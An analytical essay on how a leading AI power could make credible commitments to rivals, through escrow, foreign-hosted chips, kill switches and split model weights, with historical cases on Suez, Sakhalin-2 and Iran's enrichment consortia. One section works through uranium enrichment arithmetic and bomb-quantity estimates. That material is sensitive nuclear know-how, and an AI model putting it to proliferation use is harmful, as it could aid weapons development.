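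Spending money to prove good intentions does not help, because an aggressive government would pay the same amount and gain at least as much from calming its rivals. Promises to the public are weak too. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country profits, and foreign governments may have lost the means to retaliate.

Patell and Guest suggest milder steps that the United States could take soon. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, tell Congress more about secret weapons derived from AI, and require consultation with Congress before a first strike. A later government could undo most of these steps, but Patell and Guest think several together might reassure rivals enough if those rivals are unsure that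 the United States would gain a decisive advantage or want to abuse it. The reassurance might also only need to last until a rival caught up.

Removing the United States' ability to trample its rival altogether would be better still. Their examples include weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and missiles that disable themselves over a rival's territory. The rival would then have to be confident that nobody could tamper with the weapons, and that the United States had no other weapons, or hidden AI systems, without the same limits.

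Arrangements that penalize a government for breaking its promise fall between the mild steps and the absolute guarantees. In one paper's model, both a peaceful and an aggressive government keep their word only if the penalty is at least as large as what the aggressive one would gain by dominating. The rival still can't tell which kind of government it faces, but it doesn't need to know if the penalty is large enough. The paper describes these mechanisms as speculative and considers the United States very unlikely to accept them today.

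### Money in escrow

With escrow, an independent third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. Patell and Guest see three difficulties, and the first is when to return the asset. If the United States recovers its deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until the day after to break its promise. They suggest returning the deposit well after American AI reaches some agreed threshold, which would give rivals a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

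The second difficulty is keeping the deposit large enough. Suppose a country deposits 3 percent of its yearly income and its economy then doubles every year, as MacAskill imagines could happen after an intelligence explosion. After five years the deposit is worth about 0.1 percent of that year's income. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Artefacts might keep their value, but the custodian would have to be ready to destroy them, and an aggressive government might well doubt that it was.

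Third, a country powerful enough to overpower its rival might take the deposit back. The custodian could destroy it at the first sign of an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike the custodian and the rival at once. That is harder than striking one of them, though perhaps not for a state with a decisive advantage.

Money is also worth as much to the taker as to the giver, so the rival can't be trusted to hold it. A neutral party would have to hold it instead, and would have to stay neutral through the power shift. Holding money, however, doesn't enable anyone to sabotage an AI project.

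### Chips in another country

Patell and Guest think computing power is a more promising hostage. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run its models. It would never need the chips back, so no return date would have to be set. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. Bostrom and MacAskill both want data centres abroad for similar reasons.

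Chips would probably keep their value better than cash, because a country that relied on AI for its work would need chips to run it. But losing the chips it kept abroad would matter less to the owner if it had many more elsewhere. If a third of its computing power is abroad and it then quadruples what it has at home, only a ninth is abroad. A treaty would have to fix the proportion held abroad and provide for replacing those chips as they aged and counting the ones at home, including any in secret data centres. The owner could also keep copies of its models at home, so that it would lose computing power but none of its technology if the chips were seized.

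The larger problem is that advanced chips are valuable to everyone. A rival with a large stock of them on its soil could accuse the United States of breaking the agreement and then use them to train its own models, which is what U.S. export limits are meant to prevent. In Williamson's terms, it would be better to send chips that the holder could destroy but not use. Manufacturers could in principle build chips that stop working unless the owner keeps renewing its permission. Patell and Guest discuss related hardware controls and cite an estimate that these might take several years to develop.

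Locks would make the chips less tempting to steal, but a government that already wants to slow the American project would still be tempted to destroy them, and part of the project would be within easy reach of its police. Housing the chips in a third country would avoid that, but a neutral country is likely to face pressure from both sides. Outsiders may also destroy the chips when neither side has broken a promise, a risk shown by Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf.

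### Kill switches

A kill switch, like Bostrom's off-switch, lets foreign governments shut down a data centre that stays in the host country. It passes Williamson's test almost perfectly, because the foreign governments can't use the switch to run anything themselves.

But a kill switch also gives a frightened government an easy way to sabotage the project. With the numbers from the first row of the earlier trust table, a partner with a 20 percent share needs a trust of 0.67 to leave the project alone. If the switch cuts the cost of stopping the project from 20 to 5, the required trust rises to 0.79.

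A switch can also have the opposite effect. If the partner expects it to keep working after the project succeeds, waiting is safer, because the partner can still respond if the host turns aggressive. If that halves the loss the partner fears, from 100 to 50, the required trust falls to 0.64, slightly below where it started. But a switch that the partner expects the host to disable next year is worse than none, because the partner has a reason to press it now. The same applies to any hostage that is losing its value. A host that is learning to do without foreign chips, for example, could provoke the attack that its dependence on them was meant to prevent.

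Requiring several governments to act together, as Bostrom does, prevents one hostile state from shutting everything down. It also means a rival can't protect itself without persuading the other governments, which may be friends of the host.

The trigger could be automatic instead. Patell and Guest describe a device that cuts the power to important military data centres, or locks other key assets, if it detects that the United States has launched a first strike. They compare it to the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Once a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back, whereas Baruch had objected to the veto because it could protect violators from punishment.

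An automatic trigger would work even if no one were willing to impose the penalty, but a false alarm could set it off. A rival that could fake evidence of an American strike could switch off American defences just before attacking. Locking the assets for a limited time would do less damage than destroying them, but would also deter less. The host could also build new data centres without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that detecting such a project could trigger the penalty, though they regard this as much more speculative.

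### Weights divided among states

MacAskill's plan would also divide a model's weights among the founding countries. An established cryptographic method can split a secret so that, for example, any five of nine holders can reconstruct it, while four learn nothing. If the project encrypted the weights and split the key this way, no government could run the model without the consent of several others. As with a kill switch, a single share would be useless to a holder acting alone.

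The project has to assemble the weights in a data centre to train the model before it can divide them, and anyone who can copy them there can ignore the division. Shipping enriched uranium from Tennessee to Sweden removes it from Tennessee, but a copy of a model can stay behind, and it is hard to prove that no copy exists. In 1946, by contrast, the Americans had so few bombs that, in Goldschmidt's judgement, they could not have hidden a significant number.

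Secure hardware might make copying difficult, and foreign engineers working in the data centre might notice an attempt. But the divided model would lose value quickly, because a piece of last year's model gives little leverage over a country that has trained a better one, so the partners would need to divide every new model too. They would also have to worry about what the host had learned from the old one. Patell and Guest point out that AI can help to invent weapons that work without it, or to build a successor free of the original limits.

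A hostile partner can do less harm with a share of divided weights than with a kill switch. If its consent were required, it could block the use of a finished model by withholding its share, but it could not stop the training of the next one. It would probably use this power to bargain for better terms, which is bad for the project but safer than sabotage.

### Hostages and counterweights

Lilienthal's plan and the AI hostages require opposite designs. A chip held abroad as a hostage should be locked so that the state holding it can't use it. Under Lilienthal's approach the chip is a counterweight, so it should work for its new owner as soon as the host breaks the agreement, preferably with a copy of the strongest model beside it. A single data centre can't serve both purposes, and a treaty that calls for "distributed infrastructure" without specifying one would leave each government to guess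 which kind it had been given.

The counterweight is more likely to survive a large shift in power because, like access, it strengthens the partner as well as the host. It doesn't depend on a custodian's courage or on the host still caring about its deposit. But the United States would have to arm its partner while it was still ahead. Patell and Guest leave the counterweight out of their study because they treat it as a different strategy, preserving a balance of power. They also leave to later work the case in which several countries bind themselves at once. If the United States and China each housed some of the other's working chips, a seizure by one would invite a seizure by the other. This arrangement would be much closer to the old exchange of royal children than either AI proposal is.

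An AI version of the plan would lack the delay that the consultants of 1946 counted on. They expected a country that seized the plants on its territory to need at least a year to build a useful stock of bombs, and every country would have started from similar plants. An AI host would already have trained models and staff who knew how to improve them, and its advantage might grow within weeks. Its partners might not have time to train their own models, so they would need ones nearly as good as the host's on the day it broke the agreement.

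Which countries host the plants matters as much as how many there are. If Washington seized the American half of MacAskill's proposed data centres, Germany and Japan could respond with the ones they host, but China would have nothing comparable unless it had kept its own project.

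## When the host takes over: the Suez Canal and Sakhalin

The planners of 1946 assumed that any country might one day seize the plants on its soil. Governments have taken over a lot of foreign property since then, and economists have studied why they do it and what stops them. Most of this research is about mines, oil fields and factories, but a state that pays for part of an AI project in another country would face the same risk of seizure.

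### Why the investor's position weakens

Vernon's obsolescing bargain comes from *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book about multinational companies and governments. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out his reasoning. Before it invests, a company can choose among several countries and has money and skills that the host lacks, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has built a mine, it can't move it, and the government can threaten to take it. If the mine makes more money than anyone expected, the company sends large profits abroad and the original terms start to look like a mistake. Meanwhile, local firms learn the business and could replace the company. The host then asks, in Vernon's words, "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden, 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*), and demands more, perhaps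 higher taxes at first and sometimes the whole mine in the end.

Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and is equally likely to earn 300 or nothing. A contract that gives the investor 220 if the mine succeeds is modest, since it is worth only 110 on average. But once the mine has succeeded, voters see a foreign company that put in 100 and is taking out 220. The 100 is already spent, so the company will stay for anything above what it could get by selling its equipment and leaving, perhaps 20. The government can therefore raise its income from 80 to almost 280, even if it signed the contract in good faith.

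In the earlier model, a host keeps its word only while it would lose at least as much as it could gain by breaking it. Vernon's host has less to lose as the investor's share becomes more valuable. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found that between 1960 and 2006 governments were more likely to nationalise oil companies when prices were high and political institutions were weak. If AI follows the same pattern, a partner's shares would be in most danger when the project had succeeded beyond expectations.

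### What slows the decline

Vernon's pattern fits mines and oil fields much better than factories. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no built-in decline in the companies' bargaining power. Host governments could gain the advantage where the technology was mature and the factory had few links to plants elsewhere. Where the technology kept changing, the company's position weakened very slowly and might even improve. In Mexico, according to research that Eden and colleagues describe, the government was strongest when foreign carmakers were asking to enter its market. Its position was weaker later, when local suppliers depended on the carmakers and the government wanted their newer technology.

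A company can also make it harder for a host government to seize its assets without paying. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott got nearly full compensation and its rival Anaconda got none. Kennecott had prepared by selling future copper to customers in Europe and Asia and selling banks the right to collect the payments. Those customers and banks then had their own reasons to press Chile to pay Kennecott, whereas Anaconda had no such allies.

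*Nationality and Leverage in a Globalized World* (Wellhausen 2015), the opening chapter of a book on broken contracts, suggests that an AI project may be less safe with owners from many countries. It argues that companies and diplomats tend to fight for investors of their own nationality and ignore the rest, so a host with investors from many countries can cheat one group and still attract money from the others. By 2012 Argentina was years late in paying $300 million that it owed two American firms after arbitration. The United States suspended trade benefits, but no other government publicly backed it. Argentina then nationalised an energy company with a Spanish owner, and within months it was looking for new investors in Britain.

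Kennecott's customers and banks had claims on the same copper, so Chile could not easily hurt the company without hurting them. The investors Wellhausen studied had separate investments, which the host could take one at a time. Shares in a single AI company resemble the claims on Kennecott's copper, but a law that forced only Chinese shareholders to sell would put them in the same position as the Spanish.

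Treaties and arbitration protect foreign investors less than they appear to. Eden reports that Vernon thought investment treaties promised little and were easy to break. According to Wellhausen, governments in about 110 countries nationalised at least 150 foreign investments between 1990 and 2013, and investors publicly sued governments more than 550 times. Investors who win usually get money, often late and at a discount. The Spanish owner in Argentina accepted $5 billion in government bonds, less than half of what it had demanded.

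In *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022) argue that before the late 1960s host governments rarely expropriated oil companies because Britain, France or the United States might have intervened militarily. As that threat faded, expropriations multiplied. The companies responded by delaying part of their investment, production and tax payments, so that a host always had more to gain from waiting than from seizing existing assets. In countries with weak institutions, they reached two-thirds of a field's long-run output about two years later than elsewhere.

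*The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (2026), by the same economists, estimates the delay for American, British and French firms at two to four years after their governments stopped intervening. The delay cost each host country about $1 billion a year in revenue, although the hosts received a larger share of the profits in exchange. Holding back seems to have worked reasonably well, since even at the peak of expropriation, between 1960 and 1976, developing countries took over fewer than 5 percent of the foreign firms on their territory.

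### Suez, 1956

The Suez Canal Company had a concession from Egypt's ruler to dig the canal and run it for 99 years after it opened in 1869. French investors owned about half of the company at first, and the ruler owned most of the rest. In 1875 one of his successors ran short of money and sold Egypt's shares, about 44 percent of the total, to the British government. Five years later, Egypt also sold its right to 15 percent of the profits, and for decades it received almost nothing from the canal.

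Britain's purchase gave it large dividends but little control, because the company's rules allowed no shareholder more than ten votes. Frenchmen ran the company from Paris, and in 1956 they still filled half of the 32 seats on its board. The shares' main protection was the British army, which occupied Egypt in 1882 and kept a base beside the canal until June 1956, when the last troops left under an agreement with the Egyptian government.

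On 26 July 1956, six weeks after they had gone, President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the company. The United States had just withdrawn its offer to help finance the Aswan High Dam, and Nasser said that the canal's tolls would pay for it. Egypt offered shareholders the closing price of their shares on the Paris stock exchange on the day before the nationalisation, but would pay only after it had received all of the company's property, including what it held abroad. The British cabinet acknowledged the next day that, in narrow legal terms, Nasser had only decided to buy out the shareholders. The concession would have expired in 12 years anyway.

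The company still had its skilled staff and tried to use them as leverage. In mid-September most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through the canal stopped work. Egypt kept the traffic moving with its own pilots and new recruits from other countries. Many people in London and Paris had assumed that Egyptians could not run the canal, so Egypt's success in keeping it running weakened the case for taking it back.

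In October the UN Security Council unanimously approved principles for a settlement, including free passage and respect for Egypt's sovereignty. Britain and France were already planning an attack with Israel. Israeli troops invaded the Sinai Peninsula on 29 October. British and French forces then bombed Egypt and landed at Port Said, claiming to be separating the two sides. Egypt sank ships in the canal, which had carried about two-thirds of Europe's oil, and it stayed closed until April 1957. American financial pressure soon forced Britain to stop, and France stopped too. In 1958 Egypt agreed to pay the shareholders about 28 million Egyptian pounds, and the company kept its property abroad.

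The seizure of the shares triggered this war, but the three attackers went to war mostly for other reasons. The British prime minister feared that Nasser could cut off Britain's oil and compared him with the dictators of the 1930s. French ministers wanted to stop him from helping the rebels in Algeria. Israel wanted to end raids across its border and the blockade of its southern port, and to strike before Egypt's army had learned to use the weapons it had bought from the Soviet bloc in 1955. That last aim was preventive in the strict sense. France and Israel might well have fought Egypt without the nationalisation, but it is hard to imagine Britain joining them.

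Britain's shares did nothing to hold it back, because Egypt had already taken them. A stake gives a partner a reason not to attack only while the partner still holds it, and seizing it gives the partner a grievance. The shares had also never guaranteed passage for British ships, which mattered most to the British government. An international convention of 1888 promised free passage to every country, but Egypt had been turning away Israeli ships for years. Prompt and full compensation would therefore have done little to reassure Britain.

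Egypt also took the canal while Britain and France were still strong enough to attack. The obsolescing bargain theory describes how the host gains strength relative to the investor, but it assumes that the investor's government won't use force. Britain had removed its garrison but had not accepted that it could no longer send an army.

### Sakhalin-2

Russia took control of the Sakhalin-2 project in two stages without starting a war. The project extracts oil and gas from two fields off Sakhalin Island in Russia's far east and cools the gas into liquid for export by ship. Russia signed the contract in 1994, when it was short of money and had never built a gas liquefaction plant. Under its terms, the foreign companies would pay for everything and recover their costs from sales before the state received its main share. By the time large-scale construction began, Shell had 55 percent, the Japanese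 trading houses Mitsui and Mitsubishi had 45 percent between them, and no Russian company had a share.

In 2005 Shell announced that the project's cost would double to about $20 billion, so Russia would have to wait longer for its money. Oil prices were also rising. In September 2006, with much of the construction finished, the Russian government withdrew its approval of the project's environmental plans, and officials threatened enormous claims for damage. In December the companies agreed to sell half their holdings to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, for $7.45 billion. The environmental threats then faded. The damage was partly real, and environmental groups had complained about it for years, but according to Paltseva and colleagues, most observers saw the episode as a textbook case of a government changing the terms after the investor had spent its money.

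| Owner | Before the 2007 sale | 2007 to 2022 | Since Gazprom bought Shell's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazprom | none | 50% plus one share | 77.5% |
| Shell | 55% | 27.5% minus one share | none |
| Mitsui | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Mitsubishi | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Shell announced that it would leave the Sakhalin-2 project. In June President Putin signed a decree moving the project from its Bermuda-registered company to a new Russian one. The foreign owners had a month after the new company's creation to ask for equivalent shares, and the Russian government could refuse. Mitsui and Mitsubishi asked and received theirs, but Shell did not ask. Gazprom bought Shell's share for 94.8 billion roubles (about $1 billion), according to the Russian news report *США продлили разрешение на поставки нефти России с «Сахалина-2» в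 Японию* (Mail.ru, 2026).

Gazprom paid about $149 million for each percentage point of ownership in 2007, when the plant was unfinished. It later paid about $36 million a point for Shell's holding, even though the plant was running. War, sanctions and Shell's wish to leave explain part of the difference. The Bermuda company is a warning for Bostrom's idea of holding an AI company's intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries, because registering the owner abroad did not help much when the wells and the plant were in Russia.

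The plant could soon operate without Shell. It made 10.3 million tonnes of liquefied gas in 2025, above its design capacity of 9.6 million, as Interfax reports in *Япония планирует снижать энергозависимость от РФ*. But Russia needs customers, and Japan took 56.4 percent of the plant's gas exports in 2024. This probably explains better than any legal protection why the Japanese companies kept their shares. Russia's foreign ministry says it does not obstruct them and considers the cooperation mutually beneficial, according to РИА Новости's *МИД оценил работу с Японией по проектам "Сахалин-1" и "Сахалин-2"* (2026). After a similar decree on the neighbouring Sakhalin-1 project, Exxon left, while Japanese and Indian investors agreed to take shares in the new Russian operator.

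Japan has also become reluctant to give up the project. Russia supplied 8.6 percent of Japan's liquefied gas imports in the year to March 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Япония хочет сохранить доли в российских нефтегазовых проектах на Сахалине* (2026). The Japanese government points out that Sakhalin is close and that tankers from there don't have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. In October 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi reportedly told President Trump that banning Russian gas would be difficult. The United States has repeatedly licensed shipments of the project's oil to Japan that its sanctions would otherwise block. An LB.ua opinion piece, *Японська залежність від російського газу перетворилась на лазівку*, argues that Russia has been using Japan's dependence as a loophole.

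Japan has taken a milder line against a hostile neighbour to protect something they share, which is some evidence for the shared-stake argument. But most of Japan's restraint comes from wanting the gas, which its utilities could buy under contract without any Japanese company owning shares. The restraint also mostly favours Russia, which still took control in 2007 and rewrote the terms in 2022. Japan also had no realistic way to use force against a country with nuclear weapons.

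### What a partner could still withhold from an AI project

A partner in an AI project would keep bargaining power only through things that the host still needed and could not simply keep.

| Contribution | What the host has once the partner has made it | What the partner can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Whatever it bought | Later instalments |
| Data centres on the host's territory | Buildings, power connections and machines | Almost nothing, unless the partner has an off-switch |
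| Chips already delivered | Several years of use | Replacements and additions |
| Know-how | All that its own staff have learned | New discoveries |
| Engineers | Their past work | Their future work, if they are free to leave |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips | Working machines | Spare parts, servicing and newer machines |

Partners that contribute money lose their bargaining power fastest. Under MacAskill's plan, the host would keep the data centres that China had helped to pay for, whatever happened to China's shares. The Netherlands and South Korea would have much more bargaining power than China, even with smaller shares, because the Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines and South Korea makes chips. The plan would therefore give China the weakest protection, although China's fear of the project matters most. China could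 improve its position by supplying something the project kept needing, such as the rare earth metals that it refines for most of the world.

The faster a host's computing power is growing, the more leverage its chip suppliers have. If a host doubles its computing power every year, losing its suppliers would leave it with half of what it planned to have a year later. If it grows by 25 percent a year, it would still have four-fifths of the planned total.

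Foreign engineers give their countries less leverage over the host than it seems. When the Suez pilots went home, Egypt replaced them within days. A walkout by foreign researchers would matter if the host couldn't wait long enough to replace them, but an AI system that could do much of their work would shorten the wait.

Kobrin's finding about changing technology probably offers little protection to foreign shareholders in AI, even though few technologies change faster. In his study, the investor supplied the new technology, and the host depended on the investor for the next version. In both AI proposals, American companies would do most of the research on American soil. A foreign shareholder would mainly supply money, like a bank financing a mine, and the United States would not depend on it for the next model.

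AI models are also much easier to take than a canal or a gas plant. Egypt had to keep the canal running, and Russia had to run the gas plant and find ships and customers. A trained model, made with all the partners' money, chips and research, is a file that the host can copy in hours and run on its own machines.

In Vernon's account, the host learned to manage without the investor as local engineers gained experience, which usually took years or decades. Gazprom gained control of Sakhalin-2 twelve years after the contract was signed. In an AI project, the product could replace the partners' contribution. In the earlier model, the partner holds 20 percent of a prize worth 100 and domination is worth another 45 to the host, so the host would gain 65 by breaking its word. Suppose it would also lose 30 for each year that it still needed the partner's chips. If it expects to need them for five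 more years, it would lose 150, so it would do better to keep its word. If a sudden improvement in its models cuts that to one year, it would lose only 30, and the partner would lose its leverage in the time it took to train and test a model.

It is uncertain how suddenly this would happen, and the limits on its speed are mostly physical. Chip factories take years to build, and even very capable AI would probably speed up their design sooner than their construction. Countries that make chips and chip-making machines would then keep some leverage for years after AI had replaced the partners' researchers. But they would lose it quickly if AI improved through better software that ran on chips the host already had.

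Partners could hold something back, as the oil companies did. They could pay in yearly instalments, deliver chips only after the host had provided the promised access, and send their best engineers last. This protects them as long as the next delivery matters to the host. It also slows the project, and a host that thinks it is in a race may refuse to wait, especially if the rival it fears is the partner. A two-year delay was tolerable for an oil field, but in AI it could be longer than the leader's advantage lasts.

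Nasser seized the canal when its owners could still send an army. A more patient host of a shared AI project would leave its partner's shares alone until AI had made retaliation hopeless, so on-time dividends would not prove that the shares were safe. A partner that understood this might attack while it was still receiving dividends.

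## Joint uranium enrichment as an alternative to striking Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. Both times, Iran and the United States were negotiating, and one idea under discussion was a uranium enrichment plant that Iran would own jointly with its neighbours. This is one of the few recent cases in which governments have discussed shared ownership as a way to avoid a preventive attack. Iran's government was hard to persuade, because Iran had been a partner in a similar plant before.

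### How one plant can make fuel or bombs

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which push the heavier part towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, so operators connect many into a cascade, in which each machine passes richer gas to the next.

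Power reactors generally use uranium enriched to 3–5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent, according to Business Today's *Iran may transfer enriched uranium to third country*. Getting from natural uranium to reactor fuel takes most of the work, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 comes out at the start. Engineers calculate the work with a value function,

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

where x is the fraction of uranium-235. The work equals the mass of the product times its V, plus the mass of the waste times its V, minus the mass of the original uranium times its V. The table applies this formula to each kilogram of uranium-235, on the assumption that the waste still contains 0.3 percent.

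| Uranium-235 content | Typical use | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 0% |
| 4% | Power reactors | 62% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 89% |
| 60% | Almost no civilian use | 97% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

By the same formula, making 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 4,800 units of work. A large power reactor needs about 20 tonnes of 4 percent fuel a year, which takes about 105,000 units. A plant big enough to fuel one reactor could therefore make material for about 20 bombs a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *National Fuel Stockpiles*, this fast route to a bomb led to both the UN sanctions on Iran and the threats to attack it.

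How fast a country can enrich uranium for a bomb depends on the number and efficiency of its centrifuges, the enrichment level of the uranium it starts with, and the size of its stockpile, according to *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026). In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further to weapons grade.

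### Iran's share in a French plant

Eurodif, a company that France set up in 1973 with several European partners, built an enrichment plant in the Rhône valley. Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* lists Iran among the founders, while the Morning Star, a British newspaper, lists Sweden instead and dates the agreement with Iran to 1975. Iran held 10 percent of Eurodif indirectly, through its 40 percent share of Sofidif, a joint company with France that owned 25 percent of Eurodif. Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a 1977 report for the US government that gives Belgium and Spain 11 percent each, Italy 25 percent and France 28 percent, which leaves the 25 percent that Sofidif held.

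Separately, in 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, and in return Iran could buy 10 percent of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Islamic revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini at first had no interest in nuclear power, so the new government cancelled the agreement, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. France replied that Iran owed money for the cancelled orders.

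The two countries settled only at the end of 1991, when Iran received a total of $1.6 billion. If France had paid the whole sum at the end, the interest would have been less than 3 percent a year, while American prices more than doubled over the same period. During the dispute, pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon kidnapped French citizens, and the French and Iranian governments discussed the loan together with the hostages' release. By 1991 Iran wanted nuclear power again and asked for the enriched uranium. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its indirect share in Eurodif but never received any fuel from it.

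France did not seize Iran's shares, and Iran had walked away from the contract first. But the shares were no use to Iran once France no longer wanted to supply it. French law governed the plant, French staff ran it, and only France had access to the enrichment technology. In the terms used for AI projects, Iran had a claim on benefits without custody or access, much like a Chinese shareholder in Bostrom's AGI Corp barred by Washington from buying the company's models. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as the reason their country must make its own fuel.

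Distrust of foreign suppliers has also made Iran look more dangerous. The Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes, uses 5 to 7 kilograms of 20 percent enriched fuel a year. In 2025 Iran had 45.5 kilograms in fuel assemblies, enough for seven or eight years. Davenport thinks past trouble in obtaining fuel may partly explain this reserve. But in March 2026 Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, told reporters that it showed Iran was secretly stockpiling. The fuel contained about 9 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half of what a bomb needs, and Iran would have had to turn it back into gas to enrich it further.

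### Urenco and the stolen designs

Urenco gave its partners a much larger role than Eurodif did. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded it under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together. British, Dutch and German shareholders each own a third. A committee of the three governments, which must act unanimously, supervises the company and decides who may receive the technology. The first production plants were at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England. West Germany, the partner whose nuclear ambitions worried its neighbours most, had no production plant on its territory until 1985.

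Urenco's partners are equals under a treaty, so no single host country can change the rules by passing a law. The partners also know enough about the technology to judge the company's decisions, which Eurodif's outside partners did not. Urenco has supplied enriched uranium for half a century without a serious rupture, but its owners were allies throughout, so its record is weak evidence of how the design would work among enemies.

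Sharing the technology also helped it to spread. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. His work included translating German centrifuge documents, which were in Amsterdam because the partners were pooling their designs. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and used designs he had stolen to build the country's enrichment programme. He later passed them to Iran and Libya, according to a 2025 analysis by the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Iran's first working centrifuges, the start of the programme that negotiators have hoped to bring into a consortium, were based on these designs stolen from Urenco.

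Khan did not represent any of the three owners. The documents leaked because many people and firms needed them to do their jobs, and a partner's honesty could not have prevented it. Urenco now protects its designs with "black box" plants, including one in the United States, where the host country has no access to the machines. A shared AI project would be more exposed, since Khan needed years and many suppliers to turn drawings into a plant, while a stolen model needs only chips to run on.

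### Where to put a plant that Iran would share

In the two decades since Iran's programme became an international crisis, diplomats and researchers have proposed several versions of a joint plant.

| Proposal | Site | Owners and operators | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2005–06 | Russia | A Russian–Iranian joint venture | Iran would not give up enrichment at home |
| Luers, Pickering and Walsh, 2008 | Iran | Iran and other governments together | Washington wanted Iran to stop enriching |
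| Iran, May 2025 | Iran | Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, perhaps with American involvement | Washington did not want the plant in Iran |
| United States, May 2025 | Outside Iran | A regional consortium under international and American monitoring | Iran would have had to stop enriching at home |
| Omani and Saudi officials, 2025 | An island in the Gulf | Iran and its neighbours | Whose island it would be |

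Under the Russian offer, Iran would have co-owned an enrichment plant in Russia and could have kept some other stages of fuel production at home. The Arms Control Association's account, written while the offer was still open, suggests that Iran was reluctant because of its experience with Eurodif. In a counter-offer at the United Nations in September 2005, President Ahmadinejad had invited foreign companies to join the enrichment programme inside Iran. Early in 2006 Iran resumed enrichment on its own.

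Researchers then tried to make the Iranian site acceptable. The retired American diplomats William Luers and Thomas Pickering and the political scientist Jim Walsh argued in 2008 that Iran was enriching anyway, and that a plant with foreign managers on the premises would be safer than one without them. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, wanted every enrichment plant in the world under multinational control. *Rethinking Multinational Consortia* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) explains that a general rule would make it harder for countries like Iran to justify national plants. Von Hippel later worked with Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, on *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program* (Glaser, Mian and colleagues), which proposed limiting Iran's centrifuges first and moving to a multinational arrangement afterwards. None of these plans obliged the states with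 the largest enrichment industries to do anything, and those states did not take up von Hippel's general rule.

The idea came back in May 2025, when Iran suggested a consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran proposes partnership with UAE, KSA to enrich uranium* (2025), Tehran considered this a concession, because its neighbours would become stakeholders and gain access to its technical knowledge. Others saw it as an attempt to commit the Gulf states to Iran's side. Washington denied discussing a joint venture with Tehran, and the Arms Control Association said it was unclear whether either Gulf state would support one.

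By the end of the month the United States had adopted its own consortium plan, based on an Omani idea. The members would enrich uranium for civilian use while the United States and the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025). Iran could keep enriching at a low level for a time but would have to stop once it began to receive the promised benefits, according to Fassihi, Sanger and Swan (2025), in *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*. Omani and Saudi officials proposed a plant on a Gulf island, and Iran would probably push for one of its own islands, according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabian and Omani officials propose nuclear facilities for Iran* (2025).

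*Island vibes?* (Sinaiee, 2025) identifies the plant's location as the central point of contention, and the two sides barely argued about who would own it. An Iranian member of parliament, in Value the Markets' *An outline is emerging of the US offer to Iran*, understood the American plan as giving Iran a stake in a plant abroad. Iran was offering its neighbours stakes in a plant at home. A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium would be worth considering inside Iran and would certainly fail outside it. Ayatollah Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, rejected the American offer on 4 June.

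The location mattered because it decided who would keep the machines if the deal collapsed. Iran could lose its fuel again, as it had with Eurodif, if the plant was abroad, but it could send the foreign partners home and keep running a plant on its own soil. The size of the plant gives an idea of how much warning the partners would then have. In February 2026 Iran asked for up to 30 cascades of its IR-6 centrifuge. By common estimates, a cascade has about 170 machines and each does a little over 5 units of enrichment work a year, so the whole plant would do about 27,000. Starting from natural uranium, it could produce enough for a bomb in roughly two months, whereas American planners in 1946 had counted on a year's warning.

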